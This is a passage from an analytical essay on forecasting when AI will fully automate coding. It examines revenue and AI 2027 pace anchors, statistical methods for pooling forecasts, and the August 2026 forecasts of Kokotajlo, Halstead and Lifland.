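The AI Futures Model rules out the second path with its 105% ceiling, because the group thinks it unrealistic that humans will stay ahead on some tasks forever. That is a good reason to expect AI to catch up on the last tasks eventually, but it doesn't show when. Halstead suggests this could take longer if AI's technical skill improves faster than its judgement about what is true and its reliability in doing what the company wants. These weaknesses have already limited uplift, so the trend partly accounts for them, but it could slow if they become the main constraint.

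The reader wasn't satisfied by the reply either. A programmer who plans a component and has AI write it works differently from a manager who asks for a result and leaves the planning to AI. Managers might learn to delegate this way, but a company without coders would struggle to find managers who understand code. The reader proposed measuring independence more directly, by checking how much coding experience people have at small companies that successfully ship software, or whether a company produces more code when it hires more non-coders.

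Such measures could show that the uplift anchor predicts the automated coder too late or too early. Programmers' speedup might stall while people who can't program get steadily more out of AI. A company could then do without its engineers well before their uplift reached 32x. Or the best engineers might pass 32x while managers still needed them to turn a request into working software.

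## Company revenue and progress against a dated scenario as anchors

Uplift estimates depend largely on what engineers believe about their own productivity. Revenue is easier to count and harder to exaggerate, because customers have to pay it. For this reason, Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a review of the evidence from spring 2026.

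However, revenue is only loosely connected to coding, because it depends on a company's prices, rivals and chip supply as well as on how good its AI is. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update therefore also used a method that needs no threshold, measuring how quickly the real world is moving through the events of *AI 2027*.

### From capability to revenue

The forecasters use the annualised revenue of the leading developer of AI models, which excludes chip makers such as Nvidia. They fit an exponential curve that relates this revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

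revenue = *R* × 10^((ECI − 161) / *s*)

*R* is the revenue in August 2026, when the frontier stood at 161 points, and *s* is the number of points that go with a tenfold rise in revenue. So far *s* has been about 15. Solving for the index gives the capability level of an automated coder:

ECI at the automated coder = 161 + *s* × log₁₀(threshold / *R*)

The threshold is the forecaster's guess at the leading company's annualised revenue when it has just achieved the milestone.

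Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* put spending on Claude and GPT models at almost $10 billion a month in August 2026. That is nearly $120 billion a year for two companies, so the larger one must have had roughly $60 billion or more of that. Suppose *R* is $60 billion and the threshold, invented for this example, is $600 billion. Revenue then has to grow tenfold, which takes 15 index points, or one year at the August pace, so the automated coder arrives in August 2027.

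The forecasters don't expect revenue to keep growing that fast. Anthropic's has grown about 10x a year for several years, but the AI Futures Project thinks this will slow down soon and uses medians of 5x to 7x for current growth. If the index still rises 15 points a year, revenue growth of 6x a year means that *s* is about 19. The automated coder then needs 180 points instead of 176 and arrives in November 2027. Other invented thresholds give these dates:

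| Threshold (invented) | Revenue grows 10x a year | 6x a year | 3.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | April 2027 | July 2027 | November 2027 |
| $600 billion | August 2027 | November 2027 | June 2028 |
| $6 trillion | August 2028 | March 2029 | April 2030 |

The forecasters fit revenue to capability instead of time because capability may not keep rising at its present rate. If a shortage of data centres slowed the index's growth to 10 points a year, the 19 points in the example would take 23 months. If AI sped up research enough to raise growth to 25 points a year, they would take nine months. Extending the revenue trend over time would give 15 months in both cases.

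This works only if revenue keeps following capability when the pace changes, and it may not, because customers take time to adopt a new model. Epoch AI thinks revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because existing ones are still spreading. When growth is steady, the fitted curve already includes this delay. If capability suddenly accelerated, revenue would lag behind the curve, and a forecaster whose threshold didn't allow for the lag would predict too late a date.

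### Anthropic's growth and OpenAI's

Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and had passed $4 billion by the middle of the year, according to Palazzolo and Efrati in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic targets gigantic $26 billion in revenue by the end of 2026* gave the company's target for the end of 2025 as $9 billion. Todd reports that its revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81x in the first three months of 2026, which means that it tripled in a quarter. If Anthropic had ended 2025 on target, its annualised revenue would have reached about $27 billion by the end of March, exceeding the $26 billion that was its highest target for the end of 2026.

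OpenAI was larger for most of this period but grew more slowly, at 3x to 4x a year. Its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion around the end of 2025.

Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. Combined growth could accelerate without either company speeding up, because the faster-growing company makes up a rising share of the total. For example, if OpenAI always grows 3.5x a year and Anthropic 10x, the total grows about 4x a year when Anthropic has a tenth of the revenue and almost 7x when it has half.

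The figure of 15 points per tenfold increase in revenue fits Anthropic's history but not OpenAI's. At 15 points a year, a company whose revenue grows 3.5x a year would need about 28 points for a tenfold increase. OpenAI was the leading developer by revenue until Anthropic caught up in 2026, so a curve that followed the leader at each date should have been much less steep. Part of Anthropic's growth also came from gaining market share, which it can't repeat once it has most of the customers.

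Todd expected Anthropic's growth to slow for other reasons too. There weren't enough chips to sustain anything like 81x, and the company could raise prices only so far. He left open whether Anthropic would stay close to 10x a year after overtaking OpenAI or fall back towards OpenAI's rate. The forecasters' 5x to 7x lies between those outcomes. It is a reasonable compromise, but it is based on judgement about the market and isn't supported by the fit.

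### What the curve leaves out

According to the AI Futures Project, a company's revenue can rise a lot without any change in capability if the company devotes more of its computing power to serving customers or earns a higher margin on what it sells.

In an example with invented numbers, a company can double its sales by raising the share of its chips that serve customers from 30% to 60%. If it also raises its margin from 40% to 70% of the price, each dollar spent on running the AI brings in $3.33 instead of $1.67, which doubles revenue again. At 15 points per tenfold increase in revenue, this fourfold rise looks like nine index points, or about seven months of progress, although the AI is no better. The company can't double the share of chips again, because that would take 120% of them. Past growth from such changes therefore makes the historical curve too steep a guide to the future.

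Prices can move revenue in the same way. Renting computing power used to get about 30% cheaper each year, but Todd found that the price had risen 30% in the four months before he wrote. AI companies that pass on higher prices will report more revenue for the same work.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's August post raised further objections. One trusted revenue the least of the three anchors because much of it in 2026 came from companies' trial projects and from computing deals that suppliers were financing themselves, so revenue could keep rising even if capability didn't. Another pointed out that capability could also improve while revenue lagged, because competition will hold prices down if several companies have AI of nearly the same quality.

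Trial projects are less of a problem for a trend that has lasted several years, since customers can cancel the ones that fail. Competition is a harder problem to dismiss, because if it increases as AI improves, revenue could stay below the threshold long after an automated coder exists. Todd also thinks prices are more likely to understate the value of AI than overstate it, because companies have to compete with free models.

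Even with prices and the use of chips held constant, revenue need not be an exponential function of the index. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and tries to allow for all these influences when choosing the growth rate and threshold. That is sensible, but it means that two of the revenue forecast's three inputs depend heavily on intuition, and only present revenue comes from the accounts.

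### How much would an automated coder earn?

The firing test is about what happens inside one company and doesn't imply a particular level of sales. A company could build an automated coder and use it for months before selling it. Anthropic, for example, was using Mythos Preview internally about six weeks before announcing it.

The price of AI labour is an even bigger uncertainty. Todd estimates that Anthropic's coding tools could do an hour-long task for about $0.30, when a person would charge $30. If an automated coder sold at that price, its revenue would be a hundredth of what the same work costs today. If chips were so scarce that customers bid the price up to human wages, its revenue would equal the full amount. The revenue threshold could therefore differ by a factor of 100, which is two years of growth at 10x a year or about two and a half at 6x.

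To make the threshold less arbitrary, a reply under the AI Futures Project's Q1 2026 update suggested watching for the point when revenue from AI coding seems about to overtake the combined income of all software engineers. Assuming roughly 30 million engineers earning about $50,000 each, that income would be about $1.5 trillion. Revenue would have to grow 25-fold from $60 billion to match it, which would take until January 2028 at 10x a year or June 2028 at 6x.

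This threshold is at least related to coding, but it is probably too high for the automated coder. The leading company could replace its own engineers long before its AI sales matched the combined pay of the world's engineers, particularly if it charged much less than they do. The calculation also uses total revenue, only some of which comes from coding.

A trend in coding revenue alone would be more closely related to the milestone than a trend in total company revenue. Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year in September 2025 and over $2.5 billion in early February 2026, a fivefold increase in five months. But its revenue history is short, and much of its early growth must have come from programmers hearing about it for the first time.

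### Extrapolating to the whole economy

The AI Futures Project had tried a cruder revenue forecast in December 2025. It started with a frontier AI company's revenue of about $20 billion and assumed growth of 4.1x a year. At that rate, revenue would grow 5,000-fold in six years, reaching $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031.

The target was AGI rather than the automated coder, on the theory that an AI able to do everything could earn most of the world's income. The group admitted the method was somewhat silly, since every fast-growing technology industry so far has eventually levelled off, but it gave the result some weight because AI might be the exception.

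The date depends almost entirely on the growth rate. The line reaches $100 trillion in late 2033 at 3x a year, and in late 2029 at 10x a year. Epoch AI did a similar calculation in August 2026, starting from the much higher revenue at that time but assuming growth of only 3x a year. It found that AI revenue would equal the present world economy in about six years, but called this a "very naive" extrapolation and not a reasonable forecast.

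The August anchor avoids the worst of these problems. It extends the trend by perhaps one or two factors of ten instead of almost four, so the market has less time to become saturated, and it lets growth change when AI progress does. Both methods lack evidence about which revenue to aim for.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Forecasters can also measure progress against *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo and colleagues attached dates and figures to many events. Its timetable drew on the time horizon and benchmark forecasts of April 2025. Kokotajlo describes the method as writing a detailed scenario, waiting, checking whether events are following it, and adjusting the remaining dates to match the speed so far.

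Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, gave each quantitative prediction a pace. A pace of 100% means events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 50% means half as fast. The scenario had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, less than three months after the scenario came out. OpenAI, worth $300 billion at the start, did not reach $500 billion until October, and the forecasters graded valuation at 44%.

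Overall, they found in February 2026 that progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. The separate results varied a lot:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%, which is about a fifth of the predicted improvement.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
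- Growth in computing power was mostly on pace. The possible exception was the largest single training run, which the forecasters thought had not grown much since GPT-4.5 in February 2025, though they were very unsure.
- METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph published with the scenario. The graph contained an error.

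The time horizon result shows how much a grade can depend on the details of the original prediction, because the measurements stayed the same and only the comparison curve changed.

The result also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% when they averaged over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when they averaged over individual predictions. They preferred averaging over categories, presumably because a topic with many similar predictions would otherwise count many times.

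By August, the forecasters put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging. Some of the rise came from new data, but the forecasters had also removed older predictions from the list. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress on SWE-bench Verified had been very slow, and the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly come true. The two grades therefore cover somewhat different predictions, and some of the apparent speedup could come from the change in the list.

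Most of the scenario's descriptions of events, which these percentages don't include, also held up in 2025. The early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. The mid-2026 section was a miss because it predicted that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together, and the forecasters saw no sign of that.

### From a pace to a date

The scenario begins in April 2025, and coding is fully automated at the start of 2027, 21 months later. Dividing by the pace gives the real waiting time:

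months from April 2025 = 21 / pace

At 75% this is 28 months, which ends in August 2027. The AI Futures Project rounds this to mid-2027. At 60% it is 35 months, which ends in March 2028. Other grades give the following dates:

| Pace | Where it comes from | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category average, February | April 2028 |
| 65% | Overall grade, February | December 2027 |
| 70% | Bottom of the August range | October 2027 |
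| 84% | Median of individual predictions, February | May 2027 |
| 90% | Top of the August range | March 2027 |

The formula applies the pace so far to the rest of the scenario, so the 13-month range across the grades leaves out the possibility that the pace will change. By mid-August 2026, the real world had moved at 75% of the scenario's pace and reached about April 2026 in the scenario, with almost nine scenario months to go before the automated coder. If the pace fell to 50% from then on, the automated coder would arrive in January 2028 instead of August 2027.

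In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo used the AI Futures Model to adjust for the slower growth they expected in computing power and research staff, which moved the date for full coding automation from late 2027 to mid-2028. The simple August calculation leaves this adjustment out. Including it would still make the date later, but the adjustment should be smaller at a faster pace, because less of the wait falls in the years of slower growth.

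The method also can't detect a mistake in the part of the scenario that hasn't happened yet. Benchmark scores and revenue for 2025 could match *AI 2027* perfectly even if the scenario were far too optimistic about the last steps towards an automated coder.

The forecasters' medians were later than the scenario's dates, so a pace below 100% can still match or exceed what they expected. Lifland's April 2025 median of 2030 implied a constant pace of only about a third of the scenario's speed, and even the pace in the February grade was much faster than that.

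### Which predictions should count?

The forecasters' biggest miss in August was on public salience, or how much the public thinks about AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no change. They suspected they had picked a bad measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year before. A reader replied that the survey deserved more trust than their impressions, because people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it.

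Lifland and colleagues accepted that such impressions are biased, but a reply to the reader raised a more basic objection to using the survey at all, which is that public awareness of AI doesn't affect how fast it improves. Salience is a fair test of the scenario as a whole, but it is very weak evidence about when the automated coder will arrive. Leaving it out would have given an earlier date.

Uplift is the part of the grade most relevant to an automated coder. In February it was moving at only 17% of the predicted pace, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they had expected the speedup from AI to rise from 20% to 50%, and later decided that it had actually risen from 5% to 25%. Measured from the original 20%, the speedup has covered only 5 of the expected 30 percentage points,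 a pace of 17%. Yet it has grown fivefold, when they expected it to grow two and a half times.

Kokotajlo thinks the low grade is too harsh because uplift has been rising about as steeply as he expected, though from a lower starting point. That is a good reason not to read 17% as a rate of progress. But uplift still matters, because the scenario relies on AI's help to speed up later progress, and less help than expected should delay the events that depend on it.

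Revenue shifts the grade in the opposite direction. In the scenario, the leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion a year in 2026, and the Epoch AI figure implies that one company had probably passed this by August. Revenue is at least a measurement, unlike uplift, but it has the same problems here as in the revenue anchor.

To see how much these choices can matter, suppose there are six equally weighted categories, with four at 80%, uplift at its February grade of 17%, and salience at zero.

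| Categories included | Average pace | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 56% | May 2028 |
| Without uplift | 64% | January 2028 |
| Without salience | 67% | November 2027 |
| Without either | 80% | June 2027 |

Leaving out salience and uplift moves the date by 11 months, almost as much as the difference between the highest and lowest grades above. There is a strong case for removing salience, but whether to keep uplift is less clear. Once salience is removed, that choice changes the date by about five months.

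The uplift grade has since changed completely. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used a new METR estimate to calculate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which *AI 2027* doesn't reach until five months later. That is a pace of about 126%. From that pace alone, the formula would date the automated coder to around August 2026, three months before the estimate appeared.

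## How the separate forecasts are combined

The AI Futures Model's August 2026 forecast uses three anchors: coding uplift, time horizon and revenue. The model doesn't use the pace of events relative to *AI 2027*. A forecaster runs the simulation separately with each anchor, which gives three probability distributions for the date of the automated coder. The forecaster then averages these, giving more weight to the anchors that seem more trustworthy, and adjusts the result by judgement for whatever the model leaves out.

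### How much each anchor counts

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each chose their own weights, and uplift gets the most weight. According to a reader of the AI Futures Project's August post, who quoted the group's website, uplift has 49.9% of the weight in Kokotajlo's forecast, and time horizon and revenue share the rest.

The group favours uplift for its clearer threshold and more nearly exponential growth. The AI Futures Project says an advantage of time horizon is that it reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does.

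These are good reasons to rank uplift first, but they don't determine whether its weight should be 40%, 50% or 70%. A weather service can set its weights by checking which methods did best in the past, but the automated coder will arrive only once, so no such record exists. Cotra had the same problem with Bio Anchors and also chose the weights by judgement. Epoch AI's staff gave each forecast a subjective weight in a review of published AI timelines. Epoch AI treated forecasts from explicit models separately from those based on judgement, and warned that the weights did not necessarily reflect the staff's all-things-considered views.

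The weights matter less when the methods give similar dates. If the average dates from the three methods fall within seven months of each other, changing the weights can move the combined average by at most seven months. The weights can still have a large effect on the tails, because methods with similar medians may assign different probabilities to much later dates.

### Averaging the probabilities

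To combine the anchors, the group uses a weighted mixture, which averages the probabilities that the methods give for each date:

*F*(*t*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*F*ᵢ(*t*)

*F*ᵢ(*t*) is the chance, according to method *i*, that the automated coder arrives by date *t*. The weights *w*ᵢ add up to one. Suppose uplift has a weight of 0.5, and time horizon and revenue have 0.25 each. If their respective chances of arrival by the end of 2028 are 60%, 50% and 70%, the mixture gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 70% = 60%.

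Picking one anchor at random for each simulation, with uplift picked half the time, would give the same result. The mixture is therefore the right forecast for someone who believes that one of the methods is correct and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is uplift.

Statisticians call this a linear pool. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) traces it to a 1961 paper by Stone on how a group can make a joint decision when its members want the same things but disagree about the probabilities. The linear pool is still the usual way to combine probability forecasts.

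The spread of a mixture follows a simple rule:

variance = Σ *w*ᵢ*σ*ᵢ² + Σ *w*ᵢ(*μ*ᵢ − *μ*)²

Here *μ*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of method *i*, and *μ* is the mean of the mixture. The first sum is the average variance within the methods, and the second is the variance between them.

Suppose three equally weighted methods have means of 2028.0, 2028.3 and 2028.6, each with a standard deviation of two years. The variance within the methods is 4 and the variance between them is 0.06, so the mixture's standard deviation is the square root of 4.06, or about 2.01 years. If successive means were three years apart instead of 0.3, the variance between them would be 6, and the mixture's standard deviation would rise to 3.2 years.

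Disagreement between the methods therefore widens the mixture, but agreement can't make its variance smaller than the methods' average variance. Even if all three had the same mean, the mixture's standard deviation would still be two years. Similarly, the mixture's 90th percentile always falls between the methods' earliest and latest 90th percentiles.

Using a mixture is very different from how scientists usually combine measurements. If the three forecasts were independent measurements of the same date, their errors would partly cancel, and their average would have a standard deviation of 2/√3, or 1.15 years. For bell-shaped distributions, the 80% interval would be three years wide instead of more than five. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out this possible gain in confidence.

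### Averaging the dates

Instead of averaging the probabilities for each date, a forecaster can average the dates for each probability. The combined median is then the weighted average of the medians, the combined 90th percentile is the weighted average of the 90th percentiles, and so on:

*Q*(*p*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ(*p*)

where *Q*ᵢ(*p*) is the date by which method *i* gives the milestone a probability *p*. This is called quantile averaging.

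*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) compares mixing distributions with averaging their quantiles, using two bell curves, one centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25 and the other centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If these are equally weighted forecasts in years from now, the mixture has two peaks and a standard deviation of about 1.1 years. Quantile averaging produces a single peak at two years, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 years.

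The better choice depends on why the methods disagree. If one is wrong, the answer is probably near one year or near three, and quantile averaging puts most of the probability on dates that are unlikely under both methods. If both are rough estimates of the same thing, one too early and the other too late, two years is a sensible answer.

Averaging quantiles gives a narrower forecast than averaging probabilities (the mixture) because the distance between the methods' forecasts doesn't add to its spread. In the example with three methods, the standard deviation from quantile averaging is exactly two years whether the means are 0.3 or three years apart. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes that quantile averaging can therefore be too narrow if the original forecasts are overconfident, while averaging probabilities gives a forecast that is too wide if they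 are well calibrated. The paper proposes a compromise whose spread is usually between the two.

Quantile averaging is also hard to apply to AI milestones that may never be reached. A method that gives the automated coder an 11% chance of never arriving has no 90th percentile to average. A mixture can still include that method, which adds at most 89% of its weight to the combined probability of arrival by any given date.

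### Averaging the evidence

A logarithmic pool multiplies the methods' probability densities together, after raising each to the power of its weight:

*f*(*t*) ∝ Π *f*ᵢ(*t*)^*w*ᵢ

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the automated coder will exist by the end of 2027, logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds, which gives more influence to very confident forecasts. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance and another gives it 50%. Logarithmic pooling gives about 3%, whereas linear pooling, which averages the probabilities, gives 25%. According to the same paper, logarithmic pooling has done very well on real forecasting data.

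Logarithms are used because they measure the strength of evidence. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) shows that if forecasters start from the same probability and update on what they learn, the logarithmic pool gives the forecast of someone whose evidence is as strong as the average of theirs. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) raises the question of why anyone should average the evidence instead of adding it up.

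The right combined forecast depends on how much evidence the methods share. Suppose three methods each start with a 20% chance of an automated coder by some date, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each then adds evidence that multiplies the odds by four, so each gives 50%. If they all use the same evidence, the combined forecast should still be 50%. If their evidence is entirely independent, the odds should be multiplied by four three times, which makes them 16 to 1, or 94%. The logarithmic pool and the mixture give 50% in both cases, so they treat methods that agree as if they shared all their evidence.

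Neither pool is fully consistent. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the result of a logarithmic pool depends on how the forecaster groups the possible outcomes. Suppose one method gives 10% to 2027, 40% to 2028 and 50% to later years, while another gives 40%, 10% and 50%. Both give a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, so pooling that probability directly gives 50%. But pooling the three periods separately and then adding the first two gives 44%.

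The linear pool doesn't have this problem, but its result depends on whether the forecaster updates on new evidence before or after combining the methods. Suppose two methods have equal weight, and METR publishes a result that the first had given a 10% chance and the second 40%. Updating the mixture as a whole raises the second method's weight to 80%, while updating each method separately and then averaging with the original weights leaves it at 50%. Updating the mixture makes more sense if the weights are the probabilities that each method is right, since a method that predicts badly should lose credibility.

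### Weighting by precision

In 1969 Bates and Granger asked how to choose weights that minimise the expected squared error of a combined forecast. If the forecasts are unbiased and their errors are independent, the answer is to weight each by the inverse of its variance:

*w*ᵢ = (1/*σ*ᵢ²) / Σ(1/*σ*ⱼ²)

The combined variance is then 1 / Σ(1/*σ*ⱼ²). If three forecasts each have a standard deviation of two years, they get equal weights, and the combined standard deviation is the 1.15 years calculated earlier.

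Their example used two statistical methods to forecast how many miles airline passengers would fly in each month of 1953. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), which revisits the example, says that the example started the field by showing that the average of two forecasts was better than either. The paper also found that the combined forecast tended to miss in the same direction from one month to the next, and that subtracting half of the previous month's error made it more accurate. Forecasters can't make this correction for the automated coder because they have no previous error to subtract.

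Without a record of past errors, a forecaster would have to rely on each method's own estimate of its uncertainty, which rewards overconfidence. If three methods have standard deviations of one, two and four years, inverse-variance weighting gives the first 76% of the weight. This is sensible if the first method really is more precise, but its distribution may be narrow only because its inputs omit an important source of uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's reasons for favouring uplift concern how trustworthy the method is, not how narrow its distribution is.

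Independence is an even bigger assumption, because all three anchors rely on the same projections of computing power and staff. If every pair of methods has a correlation *ρ* between their errors, the average of *n* equally precise forecasts has a standard deviation of

*σ* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*)

Clemen and Winkler examined this problem in 1985 and showed how severely dependence limits what extra sources can add. With a correlation of 0.8, three forecasts are hardly more precise than one, as the example shows:

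| Method of combination | Standard deviation | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mixture | 2.01 years | One method is right, but nobody knows which |
| Quantile averaging | 2.00 years | Differences between methods are noise, but averaging shouldn't add confidence |
| Logarithmic pool | 2.00 years | The methods use the same evidence |
| Precision weighting, correlation 0.8 | 1.86 years | Most of the error is shared |
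| Precision weighting, correlation 0.5 | 1.63 years | About half of the error is shared |
| Precision weighting, no correlation | 1.15 years | Errors are independent |

The first three methods are appealing largely because they don't require an estimate of the correlation. But they give almost the same answer as assuming complete dependence. If the anchors do have some independent information, the mixture overstates the uncertainty.

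### Is a mixture too wide?

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a proof by Hora that a weighted average of two different calibrated forecasts is not calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting extended this result to yes-or-no forecasts in 2010.

Averaging forecasts can give too low a probability when the forecasters have independent evidence. Suppose an event has a 50% chance before anyone looks into it, and two forecasters find independent evidence that leads each of them to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Together their evidence implies odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%, but the average of their forecasts is still 80%.

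Ranjan and Gneiting's solution was to calculate the linear pool and then transform it with a beta distribution, a curve that maps each probability to a new one and whose shape depends on two parameters, *α* and *β*. When both are 1, the pool stays the same. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that when they are equal and greater than 1, probabilities above 50% go up and those below 50% go down. If both are 2, for example, 60% becomes 65%, 70% becomes 78% and 90% becomes 97%.

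The proof applies only if the original forecasts are calibrated. If they are overconfident, the extra width of the mixture may correct for this, in which case sharpening it would make the forecast worse. Researchers can usually use data to check whether forecasts are overconfident. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) also combines forecasts of when something will happen, but it can estimate *α*, *β* and the weights from past weather. Forecasters of the automated coder have to use judgement to decide whether to sharpen the model's output or widen it, and in August 2026 Kokotajlo and Halstead made opposite choices.

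### Kokotajlo becomes more confident

Kokotajlo accepted the model's result with two small changes, one of which was to narrow the distribution slightly. He was "struck by the fact" that all three anchors gave nearly the same date. He had guessed at the inputs without working out what dates they would imply, so he thought the agreement was some reason for confidence. The mixture could not narrow the distribution in response to this agreement by itself. Whether the agreement justified the change depends on how independent the three methods were.

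He also moved the forecast one month earlier because the pace comparison with *AI 2027* pointed to the middle of 2027. His final median was November 2027, so the mixture's median must have been about December. Uplift alone had given October, which means the other two anchors moved the date slightly later.

Kokotajlo's final 80% interval is 39 months wide, from January 2027 to April 2030. The uplift anchor alone gave an interval 54 months wide, ending in May 2031. Some of the difference comes from his own adjustment, which he described as slight. At least one of the other anchors probably had an earlier 90th percentile than uplift, because a mixture's 90th percentile can't be earlier than the earliest one among its methods.

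### Lifland allows for unknown errors

Lifland forecast a later date than the model's, mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same in April 2025, and he now thinks his later date looks closer to the truth than that model's. The bugs that titotal and others found in that model show that his worry was justified. In August 2026 he added less time than before because the group had tested the new model much more thoroughly.

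Unknown errors could make a forecast too late as well as too early, so they don't obviously justify a later median. One argument for a later median is that the dates have much more room to move later than earlier. Another is that a model usually leaves out more obstacles than shortcuts, because modelers can't list every step that real research involves. For example, the group had overlooked the time needed to train a new AI. The adjustment helped in one earlier forecast, but that is little evidence that it will help again.

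### Halstead moves probability to the tail

Halstead thought the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%.

Both cuts are ten percentage points, so the chance of arrival between 2030 and 2035 stays at about 20%. In effect, he moved ten points from the period before 2030 to the period after 2035, roughly doubling the probability of arrival in the later period. Applying the beta transformation with both parameters set to 2 would instead have raised the 70% to 78%.

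Halstead had reasons to move the date in both directions. Early results from P-Zero Research, a new organisation that tests AI models, suggested that Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. He took this as a sign that human-level coding might be near too. He also mentioned rumours of untapped gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Such gains could make progress in 2026 faster than the trend. He saw two reasons for a later date: weak judgement and alignment might hold AI back, and, like Lifland, he allowed for unknown errors. He didn't put a number on each reason, so the ten points are his overall impression of how they balance.

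He then applied the change to later milestones by reweighting the simulations. To match his new probabilities, runs with an automated coder before 2030 have to count about 0.86 times as much as they did originally, and runs with one after 2035 about twice as much. The milestones stay in order because each run is still a complete history.

Adjusting milestone dates by hand can put them out of order. A reader noticed that Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman AI researcher was December 2028, a month after his median for top-expert-dominating AI, which is supposed to be more advanced. He had separately sped up his forecast for the period after the automated coder, and the most likely explanation is that he didn't apply the same change to both milestones.

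### Three final forecasts

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published these all-things-considered forecasts for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters largely agree about how soon the automated coder could arrive. Their 10th percentiles are within five months of each other, but their medians differ by up to 26 months and their 90th percentiles by up to 40 years. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that it arrives after April 2030, while Lifland gives almost 50%. Changing the forecaster therefore changes the date far more than changing the anchor changes Kokotajlo's forecast.

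The group doesn't combine the three people's forecasts the way it combines the anchors. One reader found this odd and asked why the forecasts should change anyone's mind if the forecasters couldn't persuade each other. Another preferred to see the disagreement, because three people with similar information had reached quite different conclusions.

A reader who wants a single forecast can average either the three forecasters' dates or their probabilities. Averaging the dates gives a median of December 2028 and a 90th percentile of May 2050. The later date depends heavily on Lifland's tail, and would move to 2083 if his 90th percentile were a century later. Averaging the probabilities limits each person's influence to a third of the total. Lifland gives a 50% probability of an automated coder by January 2030, Halstead 60% and Kokotajlo a little under 90%, so the average is roughly 65%.

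## When agreement between methods is evidence

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in his August 2026 forecast because methods based on coding uplift, time horizon and revenue gave him nearly the same date for the automated coder. In his part of the AI Futures Project's post, he wrote that the three methods "gave basically the same answer, independently". His argument depends mostly on that independence, because the agreement would not be good evidence for the date if all three estimates came from the same source.

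### The argument for more confidence

Kokotajlo's reasoning depends on three premises: the methods gave similar dates, their errors are independent, and independent methods rarely agree when they are wrong. If all three hold, the dates are probably close to correct.

The dates seem to have been similar, since the median from uplift alone was only about two months earlier than the mixture's median. When Kokotajlo estimated dates from the pace of events relative to *AI 2027*, he also saw an "interesting convergence with the other three methods".

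Independent methods also probably rarely agree when they are wrong, because all but one of the many possible answers are wrong. Suppose all three methods are wrong, and each independently picks one of ten wrong years at random. They would all pick the same year only 1% of the time.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, makes a similar argument about forecasts of human-level AI. Between 2022 and 2023, the median answer in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and forecasts from models based on computing power moved from about 2050 to about 2030. Sarma and colleagues think that such a consistent shift across independent methods strengthens the evidence,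 and that we should be more confident when trends converge and treat divergence as a sign of uncertainty.

But these methods aren't very independent. Prediction markets often move soon after a company releases a major new model, and the researchers who answer surveys see the same releases. The dates still range from 2030 to 2047, although different definitions explain part of that spread.

Sarma and colleagues warn that all the methods share significant limitations, and they describe one clear case of false independence. The technology companies that invest the most in AI are often the ones that make the boldest forecasts, so their investments and forecasts reinforce each other. Their huge investments are therefore not a separate sign that powerful AI is coming soon, even though the companies are betting their own money on it.

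### The effective number of methods

Independence is a matter of degree. Each method's error has a shared part, which moves all the dates together, and a part of its own. If these two parts are unrelated, the correlation between the errors of any two methods is

*ρ* = shared variance / (shared variance + own variance)

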